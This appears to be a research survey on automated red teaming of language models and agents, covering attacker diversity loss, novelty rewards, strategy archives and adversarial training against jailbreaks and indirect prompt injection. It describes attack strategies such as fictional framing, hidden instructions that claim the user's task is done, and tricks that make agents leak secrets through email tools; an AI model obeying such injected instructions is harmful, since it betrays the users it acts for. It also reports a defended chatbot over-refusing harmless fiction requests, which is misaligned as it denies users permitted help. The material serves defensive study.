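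Variety in wording may still be useful, because a language model might learn to recognise a harmful request in a thriller but miss it in a screenplay. KataGo similarly learned to beat one ring attack and lost to the next. Neither Self-BLEU nor embedding distance measures how well a model generalises from one wording or attack to another.

### Measuring the loss of variety

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the narrowing in three co-training runs with different random seeds. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the learner was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. The attacker was rewarded only for success. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker was updated twice and the learner once. The learner trained to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given, and also trained on harmless requests.

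After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 test goals. Tava's measure of variety is

$$\text{retention}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

where *d_b*(*u*) is the average embedding distance between the attacks for goal *b* after *u* updates. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone.

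| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Retention, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Goals reached at the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals reached at the first attempt, after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The success rates come from attacks on the original, untrained learner, so they show that the attacker improved, but not that it kept ahead of the learner's defences. In two of the runs, variety increased before it fell, with the spread rising well above its starting value during the first few updates.

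Part of the drop comes from length. Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and by the end the attacks were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start. Tava therefore compared attacks within the same length band. The loss was smaller but still clear, since all three confidence intervals lay below 1, although they extended above 0.75, the threshold Tava had set in advance for a meaningful loss. This comparison is rough because most of the trained attacks fell in the longest band, which had no upper limit.

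Tava also stopped the experiment early, after round 12, partly because of budget but after seeing that the latest results were below the threshold. None of the runs had met the threshold at the checks after rounds 4 and 8. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the confidence intervals overstate how certain the results are.

The kinds of attack changed too. An automatic labeller sorted the successful ones into seven families. Early in training, just over half asked for the harmful content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and 14% used a hypothetical or fictional framing. By the end, 63% used that framing. The attackers favoured it despite different random seeds. It was the most common family in all three runs, with 79%, 63% and 32% of successes, though only narrowly in the third.

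All three runs used co-training, so they could not show whether the attacks narrowed because the learner was adapting to them.

### Narrowing against a frozen learner

A follow-up, Tava (2026), *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, added a run with a frozen learner and another with smaller attacker updates:

| Run | Retention after 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
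| Co-trained learner | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen learner | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained learner, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacks narrowed to a few strategies sooner when the learner was frozen, so the narrowing does not require a learner that adapts. Halving the attacker's learning rate slowed the narrowing, but it also slowed the attacker's progress.

The order of the first two runs fits the theory of mixed strategies, since only an adapting learner gives the attacker a reason to vary its attacks. But there was only one run of each kind, and the first two already differed by 0.16 by the learner's first update, though their settings had been identical until then.

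The co-trained learner did not adapt very well either. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimisation steps, and near the end of training 57% to 65% of the attacks on it still succeeded. If the learner had quickly learned to resist old strategies, the attacker might have kept using varied ones for longer.

The follow-up also found that, late in the co-trained run, between 83% and 88% of attacks opened with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others succeeded 52% of the time. The attacker had almost stopped using alternatives that worked nearly as well, as the formula for small penalties predicts.

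A measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout. The attacks for each goal shared so few of these sequences from the start that the measure could not detect their common opening. In one of the earlier runs, the families of attack became more evenly balanced while the attacks within each family grew more alike. An embedding measure can therefore show diversity falling while a count of families shows it rising.

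Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to rewarding the attacker only for success. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates of the first three runs, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. However, neither study changed the reward to see whether the attacks would stay varied. A single classifier also judged every reply, so the attacker may have been learning that classifier's biases as well as the learner's weaknesses.

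### Rewarding new attacks

One remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty. Besides rewarding success, Hong and colleagues reward an attack for sharing few word sequences with all earlier attacks in training and for having a different embedding from them. The reward for an attack therefore falls when the attacker repeats it. They also add a bonus for randomness in word choice.

In tests on small language models, this attacker produced more varied attacks than one trained only for success, and it succeeded at least as often. Randomness alone did little to increase variety. Rewarding the attacker for drawing varied replies from the target also did little, because it could get them with prompts it had already used.

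The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B, which had given none on a standard test. But the judge determined which replies counted as toxic, and one published example is a polite denial that college football is a real sport, which the judge scored as 51% likely to be toxic. An attacker that searches for novelty can find new mistakes in the judge as well as in the target.

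Novelty rewards have to be balanced against the reward for success, and Hong and colleagues warn that the right weights may vary between models. The later paper *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for differing in meaning from past attacks help at first but become less effective as training continues. Both of Hong's novelty rewards have another weakness, since an attacker using the template of genres and narrators could keep earning them by moving to a new genre.

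Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separate the choice of goal from the attack. A language model first writes a long list of varied goals, each with its own test for success. They then train an attacker model to achieve those goals. The attacks scored well on the usual measures of variety, but the attacker still relied on a few tactics for all the goals.

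Beutel and colleagues therefore let the attacker make a series of attempts at each goal. It sees its earlier attempts and gets a higher reward if the new one both succeeds and differs from them. The measure of difference focuses on style and tactics, so changing the topic should add little reward. They report that the resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and still highly effective. They applied the method to jailbreaks and to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the target reads, such as a web page.

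### Keeping an archive of strategies

Another approach is to list the strategies in advance and keep the best attack of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) does this with a grid, where one axis might be the type of harm and the other the style of attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how the algorithm picks an attack from the grid and a target cell, then has a language model rewrite the attack to suit that cell. A judge compares the new attack with the one already in the cell. Attacks compete only within their own cell, so a very successful attack that tells a story cannot displace a weaker one that claims authority.

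The archive's categories are fixed, so it can contain only as much variety as its designers thought of. The method would not find an equivalent of KataGo's "gift" weakness unless a cell happened to include it. *Rainbow Teaming* also acknowledges that the method takes a lot of computation and that the size of the grid limits the number of attacks.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use a similar grid to train several attacker models. Their grid has 14 types of harm and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. Each of four attackers specialises in some of the styles. During training, an attacker receives a type of harm *c* and a style *s*, and the reward for its prompt *x* is

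$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_y\left[P(c\mid x,y)\,P(s\mid x)\,r(x,y)\right]$$

where *y* is the target's reply, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the judge's estimate that the reply is unsafe, and the two probabilities measure how well the attack fits the request. Suppose an attack scores 0.9 for harm and 0.8 for fitting the type. If it also scores 0.9 for style, it earns 0.65. If it scores only 0.1 because the attacker fell back on its favourite style, it earns 0.07.

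Wang and colleagues compared their method, QDRT, with three others on three target models. Coverage is the share of cells for which the method produced at least one attack:

| Method | What it favours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Success | 58–68% |
| Rainbow Teaming | The best attack in each cell | 40–66% |
| GFlowNets | Attacks in proportion to their reward | 74–80% |
| QDRT | Success in the requested type and style | 96–98% |

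GFlowNets train the attacker to use each attack in proportion to how often it succeeds. If one attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the attacker would use them about 55% and 45% of the time, instead of the first taking over. *DiveR-CT* objects that this gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack.

The comparison favours QDRT because QDRT trained on the same categories that coverage counts, and because Rainbow Teaming started from a weaker set of attacks than the trained attackers did. Coverage also counts attacks that fail. QDRT's attacks on Llama 3.1 8B had a total harm score of 102 out of a possible 154, an average of about 0.66 per cell. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, QDRT still had the highest total score on all three targets.

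The number of attackers made little difference to coverage. On one target, two attackers covered 96% of the grid, and four and eight both covered 98%, although eight had a somewhat higher total score. Telling the attacker which type and style to use seems to have mattered more. Before reinforcement learning, a single model fine-tuned with those instructions covered 75% to 83% of the grid, compared with 60% to 73% for one fine-tuned without them. Wang and colleagues didn't test populations smaller than two, so one attacker trained with the full QDRT reward might cover almost as much.

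## Whether varied attacks make language models more robust

When trained attackers produce less varied attacks, the defence is weaker only if the models trained on those attacks become less robust. Researchers check this by training the same model on different sets of attacks, then testing each version with attacks it did not train on.

R2D2, a defence that Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench in 2024, trained a language model against a single attack method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and uses the target model's gradients to improve the string. These strings are usually unreadable, unlike the stories and claims of authority that people and attacker models write. A model could learn to resist them and still comply with a harmful request presented in a well-written story.

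### Two sources of attacks

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of attacks on chatbots by training two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with the same procedure. One version trained on saved attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies. The other trained on attacks from a model that had learned to attack through reinforcement learning, without examples of known jailbreaks. That attacker's reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past a refusal and one for how well the reply met the original harmful request. An attack that got past a refusal by asking for something harmless therefore received almost no reward.

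Both versions then faced five attack methods: PAIR itself, a tree search (TAP), a genetic search (AutoDAN), a set of persuasion techniques (PAP), and translation into languages such as Zulu. A refusal scored 0. For any other reply, a judge rated how convincing (*c*) and how specific (*s*) it was, each from 1 to 5, and the score was

$$\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

so a reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scored 0.625.

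The average score before training was 0.479. Training on the reinforcement-learning attacks cut it by 43.2%, and training on the PAIR attacks cut it by 28.6%. The PAIR-trained version did well against PAIR, the only attack in its test that it had trained on, but much worse against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP.

The source of the attacks clearly mattered, but variety may not be the reason. The reinforcement-learning attacker had converged on fictional and role-playing framings, which Markasserithodi and colleagues say also dominate known jailbreaks. Its attacks may have helped because many of the test attacks used the same framings. Translated attacks work differently, and the model trained on this attacker's output improved only slightly against them on one set of requests and got worse on the other, where the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

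### Hidden instructions in what an agent reads

Many language models now work as agents, which use tools to read email, search the web or move money. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an order in an email to forward a confidential report. A chatbot can refuse a harmful request from a user, but here the user's request is harmless, so the agent has to ignore the hidden instruction and still use the rest of the email to do its job.

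*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether attackers that succeed more often also produce better training data for agents. It starts with two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both trained with GRPO.

When RL-Hammer was rewarded for attacks that shared few word sequences or had distant embeddings, it earned these rewards by changing capitalization, rewording, or adding irrelevant text at the start, while its strategy stayed the same.

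*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. A well-defended model blocks nearly every attack, so the attacker has very few successes to learn from. It may settle on whatever pattern those few share, and the many failures can outweigh them in training. PISmith therefore adds a bonus for randomness in word choice whenever it falls too low, and makes the bonus larger when successes are rare.

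PISmith also gives rare successes more weight. If one attack in ten succeeds, its advantage under ordinary GRPO is +3, and the nine failures total −3. If PISmith multiplies the success by 4, its advantage becomes +12, while the failures still total −3. Both adjustments shrink as the success rate rises, so, as He and colleagues point out, the pressure to explore eases as soon as the attacker has one strategy that works.

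### A dictionary of strategies

He and colleagues built a third attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which earns a reward for successful attacks that use new strategies. To recognise a new strategy, it needs a record of the old ones, which it builds as follows:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it drew the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
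2. Another model turns each explanation into an embedding.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate all the embeddings.
4. A language model gives each basic strategy a name and a description.

The third step is called sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of *X* are the embeddings and the columns of *D* are the basic strategies, the algorithm solves

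$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

where Γ says how much of each strategy goes into each attack. The first term penalizes a poor approximation, and the second penalizes the use of many strategies at once. One of the resulting strategies pretends that the user's task is already finished. Another presents the attacker's request as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

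For a new attack, the system picks the five basic strategies that best match it and asks a judge model how fully they explain the attack. The answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score *E*. The reward for coverage is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-E)$$

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing, and one with *E* = 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack also earns nothing, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

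GRPO normally gives no signal when every attack in a group succeeds. PIPETTE-Red avoids this by comparing coverage rewards separately from success rewards. Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed, five with a familiar strategy and one with a new strategy that earns a coverage reward of 0.75. The success rewards are equal, so they give no attack an advantage. The coverage rewards give the new attack an advantage of 2.24 and the others −0.45 each, and PIPETTE-Red adds half of each figure to that attack's overall advantage.

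The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier records. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. If it covered only recent attacks, the attacker could earn rewards again by returning to old strategies, much like the cycling in games.

### What the learners gained

All three attackers trained on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal. He and colleagues collected every successful attack from each attacker and used each collection to train two learners, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

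They trained each learner in two ways. In supervised training, the learner copies the actions that the undefended model took on the same task without the hidden instruction. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, and three attack methods that had played no part in training. ChatInject uses prewritten attacks that imitate the formatting of a conversation. TAP and a genetic search write new attacks against the finished learner, with up to about 250 tries per task, so they count as fresh adversaries. The worst case in the table is the highest of the three success rates, as a share of the 40 tasks:

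| Learner | Attacker | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
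| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer and collected two-thirds more attacks. Yet after reinforcement learning on those attacks, the learner was far easier to break. PISmith's attacks gave a worse result than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, while PIPETTE-Red's gave the best result in all four.

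The training method mattered as much as the attacks. With PISmith's attacks, switching Qwen3-4B from reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the worst case from 47.5% to 12.5%. Keeping reinforcement learning and switching to PIPETTE-Red's attacks lowered it only to 20.0%.

He and colleagues also checked whether the collections differed in strategy. They built a dictionary from each attacker's successes and measured how well it explained the ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 steps. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same models. These scores come from a language model whose ratings nobody has compared with human ones, and which also supplied PIPETTE-Red's reward during training.

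### How far the PIPETTE results go

There are 40 test tasks, so the gap between 27.5% and 20.0% is 11 tasks against 8, which could easily be chance. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 tasks against 11, which is more convincing but still not conclusive. He and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. All four comparisons agree, which is better evidence than any single gap, although they use the same test tasks and, within each learner, the same collections of attacks.

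Prewritten attacks had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B in all 40 tasks, so the tasks are harder than average for that model. They were easier for Llama. Before any training, TAP broke 7.5% of them on Llama and the genetic search broke 17.5%. A worst case of 25% or more after training must therefore come either from ChatInject or from training that made Llama easier to break by search.

The models that wrote the test attacks also had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker or more tries might have broken more tasks.

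The collections differ in size as well as variety, and PIPETTE-Red's is the largest for both learners. Size may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, since PISmith's larger collections usually did worse than RL-Hammer's. PIPETTE-Red also attacked more tasks at every step. It tried six attacks on each of 12 tasks, while RL-Hammer tried 32 on each of four tasks and PISmith tried 16 on each of four. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red made 3,000 visits to tasks and the others made 1,000 each. More visits could produce more varied attacks and more broken tasks even without a reward for coverage.

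A cleaner experiment would remove only the coverage reward from PIPETTE-Red. Another would train learners on equal numbers of equally successful attacks, drawn from a few strategies in one case and from many in the other. The dictionary method comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a study of jailbreaks that He and colleagues cite as evidence that robustness to unseen attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number. They acknowledge that their own results do not show that low coverage is the only cause of the difference.

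In each case one attacker model produced the whole collection, so the results support using varied attacks but don't show that several attackers are better than one. The most useful collection came from an attacker whose reward favoured new strategies.

### One strong attack method

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) got large gains against prompt injection without rewarding variety in the attacks. They started from Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains on weak, prewritten attacks, and replaced those attacks with much stronger ones from PAIR.

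For every training example, PAIR ran eight searches of 30 rounds each. In each round, a language model rewrote the hidden instruction, the learner responded, and a judge scored how far the learner had followed the instruction. The learner trained on the best of the 240 attempts. The search always targeted the current version of the learner, so the attacks adapted as its defences changed. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

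Chen and colleagues also changed the training objective. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a good reply more likely and a bad one less likely while keeping the model close to a reference. Its reference is the undefended model's response to the text with the hidden instruction, which is often the very behaviour that the defence should remove. An ideal model would respond to that text as the undefended model responds to a clean copy:

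$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid x_{\text{injected}})=\pi_{\text{undefended}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The SecPO objective uses the right-hand side as its reference, which is available during training because the designers themselves added the instruction to the clean text.

The table gives attack success rates as a share of tasks. TAP and the genetic search had up to 800 tries per task. PISmith had 10, after training a new attacker against each finished model:

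| Learner and test attack | Prewritten attacks, DPO | PAIR attacks, DPO | PAIR attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

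Training both learners on attacks from one method made them much harder to break with three other methods, including freshly trained attackers. The new objective then cut the remaining attack success rates by a factor of two to five.

The Qwen model trained on attacks that PAIR had found against Llama, not Qwen, which suggests that the two models share many weaknesses. Chen and colleagues also used these attacks in SecOPD, a different defence, in place of its usual weaker ones, and left the rest of its data unchanged. The success rate of the genetic search fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. The number of examples was the same, so the gain must come from the attacks themselves, which differ most obviously in strength.

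This resembles the results with image classifiers, where a stronger single attack improved robustness more than several weak ones. But PAIR, though a single method, uses several strategies. Each of its eight searches began from a different template, drawn from a pool that included claims of authority, urgency and role play, and the instructions encouraged the attacker to vary its proposals. Some of the benefit may come from that variety, but Chen and colleagues did not test a version that started every search from the same template.

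PAIR attacks also helped much more here than in the chatbot experiment by Markasserithodi and colleagues. The type of task may explain some of the difference. In the prompt-injection experiments, a special marker identified text from an untrusted source, so the single rule of ignoring any instructions in that text would defeat every strategy. No marker separates a harmful request in a story from a harmless story. KataGo needed many examples of one kind of attack because it learned a narrow lesson from each, and a model that can find a general rule should need fewer.

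The rule still did not stop every attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the attacks, the genetic search broke the SecPO-trained Qwen model on seven of 80 AgentDojo tasks. On another benchmark, attacks succeeded in 140 of 1,838 cases. Many of the successful attacks on both benchmarks presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

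### Attackers that adapt to the learner

PIPETTE-Red trains against a frozen learner, and the learner then trains once on the results. As He and colleagues point out, this setup can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the learner changes. But further rounds may be difficult, because an attacker facing a well-defended learner would have few successes to learn from.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attacker should keep learning. Both the attacker and the learner were versions of Qwen3-8B. The attacker wrote whole tasks, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools returned. Its instructions covered six kinds of attack, such as prompt injection, misleading tool descriptions and ordinary jailbreaks.

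In one version of the experiment, the attacker stayed fixed after some initial training. It still wrote new tasks throughout, but it did not learn from the results. In another, attacker and learner trained together. The first three columns below are attack success rates on safety benchmarks, and ALFWorld measures how often the agent completes ordinary planning tasks:

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench | AgentDojo | ALFWorld |
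|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 30.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Co-trained attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% | – | 36.7% |
| Co-trained attacker, weighted tasks | 17.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% | 43.7% |

Co-training lowered attack success by eight percentage points on Agent-SafetyBench and by six on MCP Security Bench, which tests attacks through an agent's tools. On AgentDojo, even the full method was barely better than training against the fixed attacker, because prewritten attacks succeeded so rarely after either kind of training that there was little room for improvement.

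The last row shows the results of weighting the tasks. With GRPO, the learner learns nothing from a task it always fails, even though the attacker scores very well on it. Wang and colleagues therefore gave more weight to tasks that the learner only sometimes failed. When they applied the weights only to the attacker, attack success fell further, to 14.1% on Agent-SafetyBench, but ALFWorld performance dropped to 29.1%. Applying the weights to both the attacker and the learner gave a better balance between robustness and task performance.

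The learner was still far from safe against the attacker it had trained with. The final attacker succeeded on 49.8% of its tasks against the final learner, compared with 92.6% against the original model.

This experiment tests the effect of an attacker that adapts during training, not the effect of varied attacks. The fixed and co-trained attackers could use the same six kinds of attack, and Wang and colleagues did not compare six kinds with one. Co-training also used more computation because it updated two models.

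ARLAS, a 2025 method for web agents, comes closer to training against a population of attackers. Its learner trains against every earlier version of the attacker so that it does not forget how to resist old attacks. Chen and colleagues write that ARLAS's reported gain against weak, prewritten attacks on AgentDojo was only about 1%. The attacker can only rewrite hidden instructions within web tasks that the designers supply, so its successive versions may have been too similar to add much variety.

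### One model or two

Self-RedTeam, another 2025 method, instead uses a single model as both attacker and learner. The model writes an attack, responds to it, and learns from both roles.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against sharing parameters between the attacker and the learner, because training in one role interferes with the other. The model may become so cautious that it refuses to write attacks, leaving the learner with nothing hard to practise on. They also consider a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted unsafe to deploy as the learner. Their method, AdvGame, therefore trains two models with separate parameters.

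AdvGame also objects to making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the learner's, as Self-RedTeam does, because the attacker can then win by making the learner produce gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the learner to confuse harmful and harmless requests. When the original request is harmful, the attacker is rewarded if the learner answers helpfully, and when it is harmless, the attacker is rewarded if the learner avoids answering. The learner therefore practises on harmless requests that look dangerous as well as dangerous requests that look harmless.

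AdvGame generates its training text with a running average of each model's recent parameters. Paulus and colleagues found that this made training more stable. The average smooths out sudden changes, but AdvGame, unlike ARLAS, does not keep old attackers as separate opponents.

Paulus and colleagues report that the learner resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models and stayed at least as useful as the original model. These results don't show that separate parameters caused the improvement, because AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, judge and training algorithm.

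### The cost in usefulness

A model can resist attacks by refusing too much, and narrow training attacks can encourage this. The chatbot that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained on mostly fictional attacks answered all of 100 ordinary requests. But it answered only 44% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest:

| Type of harmless request | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Private facts about public figures | 96% |
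| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Private facts about fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |

The model seems to have learned to treat fiction itself as a sign of an attack. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this a reasonable tradeoff, since so many jailbreaks use fiction. The model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in reasoning. Attacks with more varied framings might make it harder for a model to rely on such a shortcut, especially if the harmless training requests used the same framings, but this experiment did not test that.

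Training against attacks also makes agents less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training. After supervised training, it completed 15.5% with RL-Hammer's attacks, 16.5% with PISmith's and 29.9% with PIPETTE-Red's. PIPETTE-Red's varied attacks did the least damage, but the model still lost a quarter of its usefulness, which makes its 5.0% worst case less impressive. Reinforcement learning usually reduced usefulness less. When Qwen3-4B was trained this way, PISmith's attacks preserved slightly more usefulness than PIPETTE-Red's (60.8% against 59.8%), so variety did not always limit the loss.

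He and colleagues designed a third training method, PIPETTE-Blue, to avoid the loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole episode, so an agent that ignores the hidden instruction but stops too early gets the same 0 as one that obeys it. PIPETTE-Blue also scores each token *y* of the agent's response:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\text{ignore})}{\pi(y\mid x,\text{obey})}$$

Here *x* is everything the agent has read and written so far. The top of the fraction is the token's probability when the agent is given a note to ignore the hidden instruction, and the bottom is its probability when the note is to obey it. A positive score means the token fits the user's task better than the attacker's. The agent also learns to check before each action whether the material contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request.

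After training with PIPETTE-Red's attacks and this method, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65.0%, both slightly more than before. On Qwen3-4B, the attacks and the ordinary episode score alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and token scores lowered it to 1.4% and restored the model's usefulness.

The complete method also worked on larger models. The genetic search's success rate fell from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while each model lost only about one percentage point on ordinary tasks. Training against SecPO's strong PAIR attacks also barely changed ordinary performance. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 88.9% before training and 89.1% after on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

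## Choosing and testing attackers for AI systems in use

Companies that sell AI agents also train and test them with automated attackers. To judge the results, a reader needs to know which attackers the company used in training, which it used in testing, and whether the test attackers adapted to the finished model. He et al. point out that "adaptive" can mean either that the attacker knows how the defence works or that it revises its attacks after seeing how the model responds.

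### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in what it reads. In the published tests, each conversation contained an invented secret, such as a passport number, and the attack had to make Gemini pass it on through an email or calendar tool. The attacker could not see the secret, so one attack had to work in many conversations.

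Google used three automated attackers. The first was a version of TAP, the tree search used in the PIPETTE and SecPO experiments. The second, Actor-Critic, used one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements. The third, Beam Search, added random tokens and kept those that made the target more likely to comply. A fourth method rewrote the successful attacks into many thousands of new ones for training.

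Google then ran the first three methods again, from scratch, against the trained model. The figures are the percentages of test conversations in which each method's best attack succeeded:

| Tool | Attacker | Gemini 2.0, undefended | Gemini 2.5, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (used in training) | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
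| Calendar (not used in training) | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

The fall averaged 47 percentage points but varied widely. If Google had tested the calendar tool with Beam Search alone, Gemini 2.5 would have looked immune, even though TAP still succeeded almost every time. The two models differ in more than adversarial training, so the table does not isolate its effect.

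These were new attacks from familiar methods. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that training may also protect against other methods, though nobody can measure in advance by how much.

They also tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. However, the 18% is an average over many attacks, while the 94.6% is for the most successful single attack, so adaptation does not explain the whole gap.

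Attacks adapted to a defence are not always stronger than reused ones. Google had earlier tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, each with three attackers. In 16 of the 24 cases, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as reused attacks. In the other eight, the reused attacks did better, perhaps because the defended model gave the attacker misleading feedback, much like gradient masking in image classifiers. Developers should therefore test with both adapted and reused attacks.

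One of those defences was a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. On the calendar task, the warning alone cut TAP's success against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, and the warning and adversarial training together cut it to 6.2%. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the warning. But the warning would also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it suits their simple tests too well.

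### OpenAI's browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack this agent. Before committing to an attack, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

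OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, concentrating on attacks that still succeed. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation instead. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

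OpenAI's account is good evidence that a well-resourced attacker can find new strategies, but it does not show how much safer the agent became, because OpenAI gives no success rates before and after training and mentions no attacker that it kept out of training. If the agent learns as narrowly as KataGo did, each round of training may fix one version of an attack and leave its variants. This is an inference from Go that OpenAI's account neither supports nor contradicts.

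### System cards

Anthropic has used outside red-teamers, adaptive attackers for each kind of software an agent works in, and a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the environment in which the model operates. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

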